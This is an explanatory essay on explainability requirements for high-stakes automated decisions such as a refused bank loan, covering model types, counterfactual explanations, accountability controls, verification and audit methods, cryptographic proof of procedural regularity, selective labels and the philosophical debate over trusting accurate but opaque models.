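# Explainability requirements and algorithmic complexity in high-stakes automated decisions

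## The decisions, the models and the controls proposed for them

Explainability requirements oblige an organisation to give people the reasons for a decision that a computer system made, or helped to make, about them. The debate over these requirements is mainly about how hard they are to meet in practice. Many of these systems learn their rules from data, and those rules can be too intricate for anyone to follow, including the people who built the systems.

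### One refused loan

Suppose a woman who earns £30,000 a year applies to her bank for a small personal loan. The bank's model uses her income, existing debts, repayment history and the age of her account to estimate a 14 per cent chance that she will not repay. The bank lends only when that chance is below 10 per cent, so it turns her down, and no employee looks at the file. Her income comes from a stock example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), in which a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant at £45,000. The other figures are invented.

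The European Central Bank held workshops with 13 of the banks it supervises, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. Its *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that people still made most lending decisions with a model's help, though small retail loans were sometimes approved automatically. In the United States, the New York Fed's *SCE Credit Access Survey* (2026) put the overall rejection rate for consumer credit at 16.1 per cent in June 2026, down from 23.1 per cent a year earlier.

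Wachter and colleagues sort the applicant's questions by what she wants to do with the answers. She may want to understand why the bank refused her. She may want grounds to contest the refusal, for example because the bank's file lists a debt she has paid off. Or she may want to know what to change to get the loan next year.

The bank wants to know whether the 14 per cent figure is accurate. It loses money on borrowers who default and on sound customers it turns away, but it sees only the first kind of mistake, because it never learns whether a rejected applicant like this one would have repaid. It also needs to know that the system does what the bank intended.

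A regulator examines thousands of files to check whether a bank applied the same rule to everyone and whether refusals fall harder on some group without good reason. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial* (Garcia and Garriga, 2026) illustrates what such an inquiry can find, using more than 30 million US home-purchase applications from 2018 to 2024. Denial rates jumped by 15 to 17 percentage points where an applicant's debt payments reached half of income, which a lender could easily state as a reason. With the lender and the applicant's finances held fixed, Black applicants were still 7.8 percentage points more likely than white applicants to be refused, and observable characteristics explained at most 41 per cent of the gap. That gap is not easy to state as a reason, and even an accurate explanation of one refusal would not have revealed it. An applicant also cannot tell from the gap whether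 the lender got her own case wrong.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

A decision is high-stakes, or consequential, when it has legal or similarly serious effects on a person. This wording goes back to Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). According to the commentary *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, the article covers solely automated decisions that produce "legal effects" or affect someone in a similarly significant way. Mondaq's *Profiling and Automated Decision Making Under the GDPR* counts being denied housing benefit or entry at a border as legal effects, and having an online credit application automatically refused or being screened for a job with no human involved as similarly significant effects.

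The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines its scope by subject, applying to technology that materially influences a consequential decision in a listed domain. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists the domains as employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services. The refused loan counts under both approaches.

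The distinction between high-stakes and low-stakes decisions matters technically as well as legally. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), machine learning developed around low-stakes problems such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where a few wrong answers do little harm. In a high-stakes setting, even a single false positive or false negative may be unacceptable.

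### Models, and ways of explaining them

The bank could have arrived at its 14 per cent with any of several kinds of model.

- A scorecard awards points for each fact about the applicant and adds them up. Logistic regression, a statistical method that often lies behind scorecards, multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results into a number z, and turns z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Anyone who has the weights can redo the calculation by hand.
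- A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions (is income above £35,000? has the applicant missed a payment this year?), and the path of answers leads to a prediction.
- An additive model also sums one term per input, but each term is a curve instead of a fixed weight. Estimated risk might fall steeply as income rises to £40,000 and hardly move after that. A reader can inspect each curve separately.
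- Boosted trees are hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, which the training procedure builds one after another so that each corrects errors left by those before it. The prediction is the sum of them all. Models based on decision trees were the main kind for credit scoring at the 13 banks, as Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report.
- A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple non-linear function. Its internal state can involve millions of interacting quantities, none of which need correspond to anything a loan officer would recognise.
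- A language model is a very large neural network trained to predict text. A lender could give it the whole application file and ask for a verdict, though none of the 13 banks reported using generative AI for credit scoring. Small changes to the input can shift its output a good deal, which makes stable explanations hard to produce, according to *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an article on the OECD's AI website.

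An interpretable model is a model that people can read directly. Scorecards, small trees and additive models usually qualify, but the type of model is not enough to tell, since nobody can take in a tree with 5,000 branches. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that interpretability depends on the domain and has no all-purpose definition. Rudin writes that the designer usually constrains the model's form so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know, for instance by forcing estimated risk to rise with missed payments. For tabular data like a loan file, having few terms is often a fair measure of interpretability, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

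Rudin distinguishes two reasons a model may be opaque. It may be too complicated for anyone to understand, or its owner may keep it secret. For example, a bank can understand its own twelve-line scorecard, but an applicant cannot if the bank keeps it secret.

When people cannot interpret a model directly, they can try a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after training. Two kinds are common.

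A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the model's result. Suppose the average applicant's estimated risk is 6 per cent, eight percentage points below the refused woman's. An attribution might assign five of those points to her income and four to her debts, and subtract one for her long-standing account. SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods of this type.

A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues define it as a statement that the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned p′ if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. For the loan, the bank would tell the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. This gives her something to act on, which "five points for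 income" does not, and the bank can say it without revealing how the model works.

The definition is imprecise, as those who proposed it acknowledge. Many counterfactuals are usually true at once, such as one about a higher income and another about smaller debts, and the smallest change may be one that the person cannot make. "Everything else constant" is also artificial, because a person who adds £15,000 to her income has probably changed jobs.

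The ECB found that the banks in its workshops had no common understanding of what counts as explaining a model. Most said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, some by quantifying the contribution of each input. Others could name the main risk drivers but could not explain the process in detail.

### The case against blanket mandates

In May 2018, days before the GDPR took effect, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank within the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), published *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability* (New and Castro, 2018). New and Castro distinguish transparency (disclosing code or data) from explainability (making an algorithm's workings understandable to the people who use it). They oppose a general mandate for either.

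Their strongest objection concerns accuracy. They argue that as an algorithm gets more complex, it typically gets both more accurate and harder to explain, so requiring explanations in effect requires worse AI. They cite Deep Patient, a system that researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital trained on the records of 700,000 patients. It predicted disease substantially better than other methods, but its developers did not know how. A self-driving car is a more extreme example, because even a slight loss in its ability to tell a pedestrian from a picture of one on a billboard could kill someone. Neither example closely resembles a loan file, however, and Rudin calls it a myth that such a trade-off is necessary for data of that kind.

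New and Castro also see a double standard in demanding explanations only from algorithms. Employers do not have to publish their reasons for rejecting each CV, and taxi drivers do not have to account for every passenger they drive past; the law judges both by outcomes. Where a decision does warrant reasons, New and Castro think the duty to give them should apply whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision. US credit law already works this way for refused loans, and they accept that a lender breaks the law if its algorithm cannot supply the reasons. They reject a rule for algorithms only, which a firm could escape by handing the decision back to a human.

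Several of their other points tell mainly against publishing code. Competitors could copy it. Website owners gamed Google's PageRank once they knew which factors it used. When Reddit released part of its ranking algorithm, expert programmers disagreed publicly about what it did. These are real problems, but they have much less force against telling one applicant that £45,000 would have been enough. (A lender who answered thousands of such queries would give away something of its rule, so the force is not nil.)

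New and Castro base their position on incentives. They expect a bank to fix a flawed model without being required to, because misjudging applicants loses it money. They concede that this argument fails when the harm from a mistake falls on someone else, as when a parole board relies on a biased score. In such cases they would accept targeted mandates: open-source code for algorithms that influence judges, and impact assessments for public agencies. Lending fits their argument less well than they suggest, because a bank's accounts show its losses from defaults but not the profit it missed by rejecting applicants who would have repaid.

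### Six controls

New and Castro propose "algorithmic accountability" instead of a mandate. The operator (the organisation that deploys the system) should be able to verify that the system works as intended and to find and correct harm. When a system has broken the law and done significant damage, regulators would examine which controls the operator had in place and punish carelessness more heavily than honest error. New and Castro describe six controls, which the table applies to the loan.

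| Control | What it involves | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Disclosing code or data, publicly or to an auditor bound to secrecy | An outside firm reads the bank's scoring code |
| Explainability | Giving an intelligible rationale for outputs | The bank tells the applicant which facts counted against her |
| Confidence measures | Reporting how sure the system is of an output | Doubtful cases go to a loan officer |
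| Procedural regularity | Applying one algorithm in the same way to every case | The bank shows that it ran the same model on her file as on all others |
| Impact assessment | Studying effects before and during use | The bank works out in advance whom the new model would turn away |
| Error analysis | Measuring mistakes and looking for patterns in them | The bank compares predicted with actual defaults, group by group |

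Transparency, explainability, confidence measures and procedural regularity serve to check the operator's intentions. Impact assessment and error analysis serve to find harm.

New and Castro attach conditions to most of the proposed controls. Transparency suits static and fairly simple tools, such as sentencing scores with fixed weights. An explanation would in theory be the most direct check, provided someone could verify that it was correct. But building explainable systems was hard enough that the US defence research agency DARPA put $75 million into the problem in 2017. New and Castro regard confidence measures as relatively simple. For example, a bank's fraud detector could flag a payment for human review instead of blocking it when its confidence is only 80 per cent.

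They draw on the computer scientist Joshua Kroll for procedural regularity, who points out that cryptographic techniques can prove that the same process ran in every case without revealing the process. In their error analysis, they distinguish sloppy coding, flaws built into the algorithm and random variation, and they expect any worthwhile system to make some errors.

All six controls reflect the operator's point of view. The bank, for example, checks whether the system does what the bank intended. As described here, only explainability gives refused applicants anything they can use.

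### Stapp's grid

Three days later Stapp (2018), in *Whither Algorithmic Accountability?*, reviewed the report for the Niskanen Center, another think tank. He liked it, but noticed that New and Castro's scheme mostly covers what regulators should do after an injury. He proposed deciding what operators should do beforehand by sorting cases according to the complexity of the algorithm and the importance of the decision.

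On his account, complexity makes an acceptable level of explainability harder to reach, but it does not necessarily stop anyone from verifying an outcome, because the outcome "is simply what is observed" and observing it takes no knowledge of how the model works internally. Greater importance raises the level of assurance people can reasonably expect. Combining complexity and importance gives four boxes.

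| | Simple algorithm | Complex algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Unimportant decision | Probably no new rules | Probably no new rules |
| Important decision | Some explanation of the decision may be worthwhile | Mandates for confidence measures, proof of procedural regularity or error analysis might be necessary |

Stapp labelled the grid a work in progress and invited comments, so it would be unfair to hold him to every line. Still, just before presenting it he writes that a highly consequential decision almost certainly calls for measures such as "maximal explainability", yet the bottom row drops explanation when the decision is important and the algorithm complex. Read literally, the grid also lets the operator choose its own obligations. If the bank replaces its scorecard with boosted trees, it no longer has to explain its decision, even though the loan matters just as much to the applicant.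 The grid has an axis for complexity but none for secrecy, so the secret scorecard counts as simple.

Both texts come from organisations that favour light regulation, and say so. ITIF (2018) announced the New and Castro report as a case for "light-touch regulation", with Castro warning that policymakers might overregulate. Stapp endorses their "innovation principle" over precaution and argues that human minds are black boxes too. The Center for Data Innovation has kept to the position since. In comments to US regulators the Center for Data Innovation (2019) wrote that opacity is no disadvantage unless the particular decision calls for explanation, and the Center for Data Innovation (2023) urged that audits look for the causes of harmful mispredictions and not require every decision to be explainable. None of this makes the claims wrong. It is a reason to test them against evidence from elsewhere,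 and most of them can be tested:

- People can check an outcome without understanding the model. Formal work on verification bears on this, as does the philosophical argument over whether a good track record is reason enough to rely on a system that nobody understands. For lending, a great deal hangs on which outcomes the bank ever gets to see.
- Complexity makes explanation harder. Theorists can work out how much computation an explanation takes for each type of model, and experimenters can build models whose workings they already know and see whether explanation methods recover them.
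- Important decisions sometimes need complex algorithms. Stapp takes this for granted by having a right-hand column at all. Benchmarks that run simple and complex models on the same data show how much accuracy a lender would give up by staying on the left.
- An explanation does the person who receives it some good. Only experiments and surveys with people can establish that.
- Confidence measures, proof of procedural regularity and error analysis protect people where explanation fails. The mathematics of confidence measures shows what they guarantee and on what assumptions. Reports on deployed systems show whether such controls caught real errors, and the legal record shows whether courts and regulators accept them in place of reasons.

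## How a result can be checked without understanding the model

Stapp argues for tolerating complex models on the grounds that anyone can observe an outcome without knowing what produced it. This is plausible, but "verifying" a result can mean at least four things. Some answers come with a proof that an outsider can check. For others, an examiner can run the system on cases with known answers and count its mistakes. An operator can prove that it applied the rule it had committed to. And sometimes people can only wait and see what happens. These checks offer quite different assurances, and a refused loan applicant can get only some of them.

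### Answers that come with a proof

Suppose a computer reports that 8,633 is the product of 89 and 97. Finding the two factors takes some searching, but checking them takes one multiplication. The check is the same whether the factors came from an algorithm designed for the task, a neural network or a lucky guess.

Some mathematical proofs can now also be checked without being understood. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model on 372 mathematical problems. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the conjecture states, roughly, that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even to approximate poorly. The proof has a version in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*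 (2026), written the day after the release, almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help, but people's difficulty understanding the proof doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

Only some of the results have a Lean version. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the two that depended on it. Lean would reject an argument with such an error. People still have to read the theorem statement, because Lean would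 also accept a correct proof of something slightly different from the conjecture.

A proof can also take the form of a conversation. In an interactive proof, a weak but trustworthy checker (the verifier) questions a powerful party that it does not trust (the prover), then accepts or rejects the claim. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the two standard conditions:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, the honest prover gets the verifier to accept it with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
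- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever the prover does.

The two error probabilities must add up to less than 1. Soundness is the useful condition for someone dealing with an opaque model, because it holds even if they don't know how the prover came up with its messages.

Freivalds' test shows how a verifier with little computing power can check a matrix multiplication. A prover claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. The verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is correct, the two always match. If even one entry of C is wrong, they differ at least half the time, so a wrong C has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten tests with fresh random columns. For tables with 1,000 rows and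 1,000 columns, computing the product by the textbook method takes a billion multiplications, while each test takes at most about three million.

People make mistakes that an algorithm would not. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) therefore use a fallible person as the verifier and a language model as the prover. They aim for what they call verifiability without transparency, meaning that the person can use the checks alone to decide whether to accept a claim, without seeing inside the model.

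Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person carries out a check correctly. A false claim then passes a check with probability at most q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q). The person starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after every passed check. One failed check ends the review. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ. The chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. But each additional check gives a true claim another chance to fail because someone makes a mistake.

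In one worked example, a person can check a matrix product either by multiplying the two matrices in full or by running five of Freivalds' tests, which takes the same total effort. Full multiplication is exact in principle, but people make mistakes, so the chance of accepting a wrong product could be as high as 6.2 per cent, compared with at most 3.3 per cent for the five tests. These figures depend on assumptions about how reliably people calculate. If full multiplication is only half as mentally demanding as Zhang and colleagues assume, it also meets their 5 per cent target.

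Freivalds' test is powerful because one wrong entry makes at least half of all possible tests fail. Most claims do not have this property. Zhang and colleagues also discuss a conference organiser who checks an AI-written schedule by drawing requirements at random, such as a rule that a certain speaker's two sessions must not overlap. If the schedule breaks one requirement out of 100, each draw has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. The organiser would need 299 draws to be 95 per cent sure of finding it, but only 100 checks to go through the whole list.

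Developers can also train models to prove their answers correct. In the self-proving models of Amit and colleagues, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, a fixed, hand-written verifier questions the model about each answer. The verifier must be sound against every prover, while the model's success at convincing it is measured as an average over inputs. When the model fails to convince the verifier, the user therefore usually gets no answer rather than a false one. Hammond and Adam-Day train the verifier too, because nobody can write one by hand for some tasks, such as judging whether code does what a loosely worded request asked for. This extends the method to more tasks but weakens the guarantee, because a verifier trained to be right on average may still accept some wrong code.

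None of these methods can certify the bank's forecast. Zhang and colleagues limit their model to statements with a definite truth value that a procedure could in principle settle. A procedure could settle whether the bank's model gives 14 per cent for this file, but no calculation on her file can settle whether she would have repaid. Even a better model would not provide a certificate for that.

### Error rates on known cases

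A bank can measure how often its forecasts are wrong even if it cannot prove that any single forecast is right. An examiner collects cases where the correct answer is known (for example, whether each past borrower repaid), runs the model on them and counts the errors. The examiner then needs to know how many cases are enough.

Let p be the model's true error rate and p̂ the share of errors among n cases drawn independently and at random. The two will usually differ a little by luck. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often they differ by ε or more:

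P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The examiner wants this probability to be no higher than some small δ. Setting 2e^(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) at 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), the numerator is ln 40, or about 3.689, and the denominator is 0.0002, so the examiner needs about 18,450 cases. Halving the margin quadruples the number, to about 73,800. The formula is conservative because it covers every possible error rate. If the examiner knows that the rate is around 5 per cent, the usual approximation gives about 1,800 cases for the original margin.

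The formula does not depend on the model, so the same sample works for a twelve-line scorecard, a neural network or a person. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology called for "black-box studies" of forensic examiners who compare fingerprints or marks on bullets by eye. In these studies, researchers give many examiners items whose origin the researchers know, and count the wrong answers without asking how the examiners reached them. This treats people and algorithms equally, as New and Castro ask.

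The margin of error for a whole population can be far too narrow for a group within it. If a group makes up 2 per cent of applicants, a random sample of 18,450 contains about 369 of its members, and the margin for that group is seven percentage points.

An outside auditor may not be able to afford to label thousands of cases. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how to move most of this work to the model's owner. To check a claimed rate to within a margin g, the auditor draws a number of cases proportional to 1/g². The owner reports the result for every case, and the auditor rechecks a random selection proportional to only 1/g. To shift the average by one percentage point, a dishonest owner would have to misreport at least 1 per cent of the results, and about 300 random rechecks have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one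 of those. The paper also proves that when the cases come from the real world, no protocol can in general work with a sample smaller than about 1/g².

The scheme also requires the owner and the auditor to agree roughly on what counts as an error. If their judgments differ by an average of κ, the usable margin shrinks from g to g − 2κ, so an average disagreement of half a point eliminates a margin of one point. This hardly matters for loans, because both sides can agree on whether a payment was missed, but it would matter for a model that rates job interviews.

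An auditor can do even better with two rival informants. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) consider a buyer choosing between two models with help from two competing parties, at least one of which is honest. In their simplest protocol, the buyer sends both parties the same sample and asks them for the models' outputs and the true answers. If the parties disagree anywhere, the buyer needs to look up only one disputed value, and then believes whichever party got it right. Their example is a pair of models that predict how proteins interact, where finding one true answer requires a costly laboratory experiment.

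All these guarantees assume that the test cases come from the population on which the operator will use the model, and that the model does not change. Companies can also cheat certification, as Volkswagen did when it designed engine software to defeat emissions tests.

### Proof that the bank followed its own rule

The woman the bank refused may care less about its average accuracy than about whether it treated her like everyone else. Publishing the source code would not show whether it did. Kroll, Huey and colleagues point out in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that the code for a machine-learned model reveals only the training method, not the rule learned from the data. Even someone who has the full rule cannot tell whether the bank applied it to her file.

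Kroll and colleagues want operators to prove procedural regularity, meaning that the same announced rules governed every case. Their method uses two cryptographic tools.

The first is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The bank runs a digital file through a public procedure and gets a short string and an opening key. It publishes the string and keeps the key. Nobody can work out the file's contents from the string, and the bank cannot feasibly find a different file and key that match the string.

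The other tool, a zero-knowledge proof, convinces an observer that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Hammond and Adam-Day state the precise definition, which is that for any true statement, the observer could have produced, without the prover, a conversation practically indistinguishable from the real one. The observer therefore learns nothing from the conversation except that the statement is true.

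For the loan, the procedure would go like this:

1. Before it takes any applications, the bank commits to its model. It publishes the resulting string, A, somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
2. When the woman applies, the bank commits to her data (string B) and to its decision (string C).
3. The bank gives her a zero-knowledge proof that the model behind A, run on the data behind B, produces the decision behind C.
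4. She or anyone else compares A with the string in other applicants' records. If the strings are the same, the same model decided all the cases.
5. If she sues, the court orders the bank to open the commitments and checks that the contents fit the published strings.

The early date in step 1 stops the bank from fitting its rule to particular people. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a corrupt tax authority that picks the people it wants to audit and then writes a rule that selects them. Step 3 is needed because a commitment alone does not prevent lying. The bank could seal gibberish or destroy the key, and a court would then know that the bank had misbehaved but not what it had done.

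If the rule involves chance, as in the US visa lottery that Kroll and colleagues use as their main example, the operator must also show that it did not choose the random numbers to get the results it wanted. The software can compute all the random numbers from one starting value, and the operator can derive that value from inputs outside its control, such as a public dice roll or a number that each applicant supplies.

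Similar proofs can establish some properties of the rule itself. A bank could prove that an applicant's score would have been the same if her recorded gender had been different, or that the model uses certain data only for certain purposes. Neither proof would show that the model is fair. A model that doesn't use race can still reject applicants from one racial group more often, because other inputs vary with race.

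The computation needed to produce a proof generally grows with the number of operations in the model's calculation. A scorecard needs perhaps a dozen multiplications, while a large language model performs billions of operations for each word. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can be inefficient for some applications, and they want designers to build them in from the start because adding them to a finished system is much harder. The regressions and tree-based models that banks mostly use for credit scoring should be among the easier cases.

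Procedural regularity does not make a policy a good one, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, and a bank could produce 10,000 valid proofs that it had applied a foolish rule. Nor does it make the data true. If the woman's file lists a debt that she has paid off, the bank seals the mistake into B and the proof still succeeds. A model's accuracy also depends on facts outside the computation. Canetti and colleagues note that efficient methods for verifying that an untrusted party ran a computation correctly appear ill-suited to assessing accuracy, even when the checker has the model's code.

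### Waiting for the outcome

For approved loans, those facts eventually become known, because the borrower either repays or does not. Stapp's remark about observing outcomes applies best to this type of checking, which does not require cryptography or the cooperation of the model's designers.

However, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability estimate is accurate. If the woman had received the loan, either repayment or default would have been consistent with the bank's estimate that she had an 86 per cent chance of repaying. The bank can test the estimate only on a large group. Among 1,000 borrowers to whom the model assigns a 14 per cent chance of default, about 140 should default.

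Outcomes also come late. The bank will not know the full result of a five-year loan made in December 2026 until December 2031, and by then it will probably be using a different model to lend to different people. Early missed payments give it some warning, but they are not the outcome it set out to predict.

The population can change much faster than that. The US rejection rate for consumer credit fell between mid-2025 and mid-2026, which suggests that lenders had relaxed their standards or that different people were applying. Default rates among people who borrowed in 2025 may therefore not predict default rates among 2026 borrowers well. Some systems also update their rule after every decision, as Kroll and colleagues note. The track record of such a system comes from many slightly different rules, none of which is still in use.

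### The applicants whose outcome nobody sees

Waiting never reveals how refused applicants would have done if they had been accepted. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the outcome is known only for people who received a particular decision.

Suppose 10,000 people apply to the bank. It approves 6,000 of them, and 5 per cent of those default. If an approval counts as a prediction that the person will repay, and a refusal as a prediction that they won't, the bank was right about 5,700 of the people it approved and wrong about 300. It doesn't know whether the other 4,000 would have repaid. Its accuracy across all applicants could therefore be anywhere from 57 per cent (5,700 people), if all 4,000 would have repaid, to 97 per cent (9,700 people), if all 4,000 would have defaulted.

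The bank's records are compatible with any figure from 57 to 97 per cent. More data of the same kind, even from ten million applicants in the same proportions, would not narrow this range, because its width is the share of applicants the bank refuses. The sample-size formula does not apply here because it assumes a random sample, and the bank chose its borrowers for being likely to repay.

The bank could narrow the range by lending to some people it would normally refuse, though it would lose money on those who default. Suppose it approves 400 of the 4,000 at random and 120 default. That is 30 per cent, so it can estimate that about 1,200 of the 4,000 would have defaulted. Its estimated accuracy over all applicants is then 69 per cent, and the formula gives a margin of just under three percentage points either way.

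An accuracy of 69 per cent does not necessarily mean that the model is bad. With its cut-off at 10 per cent, the bank expects that many of the applicants it refuses would have repaid. It refuses them because one default can cost as much as it earns in interest on several sound loans. So if a refused applicant would have repaid, that does not show that the bank made a mistake by its own standards. A fairer test of the model is whether 14 per cent of refused applicants with a score of 14 per cent would default, but the bank needs the same random approvals to find that out.

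The remedy is more feasible for some decisions than for others. A benefits agency that investigates only the claims its model flags can add a random sample of unflagged claims at modest cost. A parole board could hardly release a random sample of the prisoners it considers dangerous, because they could harm other people.

### From the average to one applicant

Suppose the bank runs the experiment and publishes the results. The refused woman learns that 70 per cent of people in her position would have repaid, but that figure depends on how "her position" is defined. Among refused applicants with her income, it might be 75 per cent, and among those who have held an account as long as she has, it might be 90. All of these figures can be correct. She belongs to all of the groups, and nothing in the data determines which group is the right one for judging her case.

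People in a narrower group resemble her more closely, but there are fewer of them. For a group of 20, the sample-size formula gives a margin of 30 percentage points, too wide to be much use to her. A measured error rate can therefore be sound evidence about the bank's lending as a whole without showing whether the bank was wrong about her. Philosophers disagree about whether a good record is still reason enough for her to accept the decision.

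## Whether a verified record of accuracy is enough

Suppose the bank has run the experiment with random approvals and found that its model forecasts defaults as well as any available method. Some philosophers think this is all the justification the bank needs. Others think the bank still owes the refused woman its reasons, or that its accuracy figure measures the wrong thing. Much of the dispute is about medicine, where a less accurate model can lead to deaths.

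### The comparison with medicines

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors have always used treatments they could not explain. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes two of his examples: doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and after half a century of use nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Confident explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much of the breast as possible because a theory of the disease implied that this would stop cancer returning. A series of trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

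London's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors may use a treatment that nobody can explain if good tests show that it works.
2. A verified record of accuracy shows, in the same sense, that an opaque model works.
3. So doctors may use such a model, and a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate ones is "simply a lethal prejudice".

Hardly anyone disputes the premise about treatments, but the premise about models is weaker because a drug trial and an accuracy test measure different things. In a trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, and count how many recover. An accuracy test compares predictions with records, which doesn't show what happens to patients once doctors act on the predictions. This gap is the basis of Hatherley and colleagues' main reply to London. The reply has less force than the slogan suggests, because London also called for trials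 that compare models with existing care and measure outcomes that matter to patients.

London limits the argument to fields where people understand the causes poorly. Lending only partly fits, because nobody has a full theory of default, but lenders can see why debt payments that take half of someone's income are a bad sign. Lending also differs from medicine in that a doctor and patient usually want the same result from a drug, whereas a bank's model can meet the bank's standards and still refuse someone who would have repaid.

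### The pneumonia patients who looked safe

In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a case in which an accurate model would have been dangerous. The task was to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could decide who needed the most care. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. But in the patient records, people with asthma surprisingly died less often than other patients.

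Asthma patients with pneumonia did die less often than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that treated them at home because of their low risk scores would have removed the extra care that kept those scores low. Caruana and colleagues preferred a more transparent model, in which they could see and change the weight on asthma.

London draws a different lesson. The prediction was correct about who dies under the usual care, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs that care. On this view, the remedy is to test a model for the exact decision it will inform. The question is then whether a better test would have caught the problem.

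Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 per cent of pneumonia patients have asthma. These patients receive intensive care and 5 per cent of them die, but 15 per cent would die without it. Among all other patients, 10 per cent die. In a test on past records, the model's predicted death rate for asthma patients would match the recorded rate of 5 per cent. A larger sample would only confirm the same misleading figure more precisely.

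A randomised trial, in which doctors follow the model for some patients and treat the rest as before, could still fail to reveal the problem. Suppose the model helps doctors to cut deaths among patients without asthma from 10 to 9 per cent, but leads them to withhold intensive care from patients with asthma. The overall death rate falls from 9.75 to 9.3 per cent, so the trial looks like a success, although deaths among asthma patients have tripled. The researchers would notice this only if they counted those patients separately. With about 140 asthma patients in each arm, the trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, but about 14 people would have died because their doctors followed the model.

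A silent trial would be safer. The model scores each patient while doctors treat them as usual, without seeing the scores. An examiner then lists the patients whom the model rated safe but doctors sent to intensive care. Asthma patients would stand out on this list without anyone having to look inside the model.

Better tests could have caught the error, but reading the model was quicker and put no one at risk. Reading the model revealed the error because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If they hadn't known, the asthma term would have looked like a discovery, and only a trial could have shown that it was wrong. London also warns that people who can read a model's associations may mistake them for causes.

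A bank could make the same error. If its staff had always phoned customers who missed payments and rearranged their instalments, those customers would look safe in the records. They might default much more often if the bank relied on the model to lend to them and stopped calling.

### Trusting a process that is usually right

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend what they call computational reliabilism, the more general claim that people are justified in believing a model's output if the model gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, medical staff can trust the chemotherapy dose that an AI system recommends because the system is reliable, whether or not anyone can follow its calculation.

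Their notion of reliability requires more than a high score. The evidence includes checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether the results are artefacts of how the model was built, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, illustrates why experts matter with a system that rates criminality from photographs of faces. The system might do well on a test set, but it would not count as reliable because experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality.

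Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot substitute for reliability. If a second algorithm explains the first, someone must show that the second is right, and it may be just as opaque. This is a reason not to rely on post-hoc explanations alone. It applies much less to a twelve-line scorecard, which people can read without a second algorithm.

Black hole imaging is a hard test of the reliabilist view because the telescope data are so sparse that many very different images fit them. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers can rely on opaque machine learning even here, but only where other methods independently check the results. With such checks, they see little need for explainable methods. The bank can independently check its decisions to lend, since borrowers repay or default, but it can check its refusals only if it approves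 some of those applicants at random.

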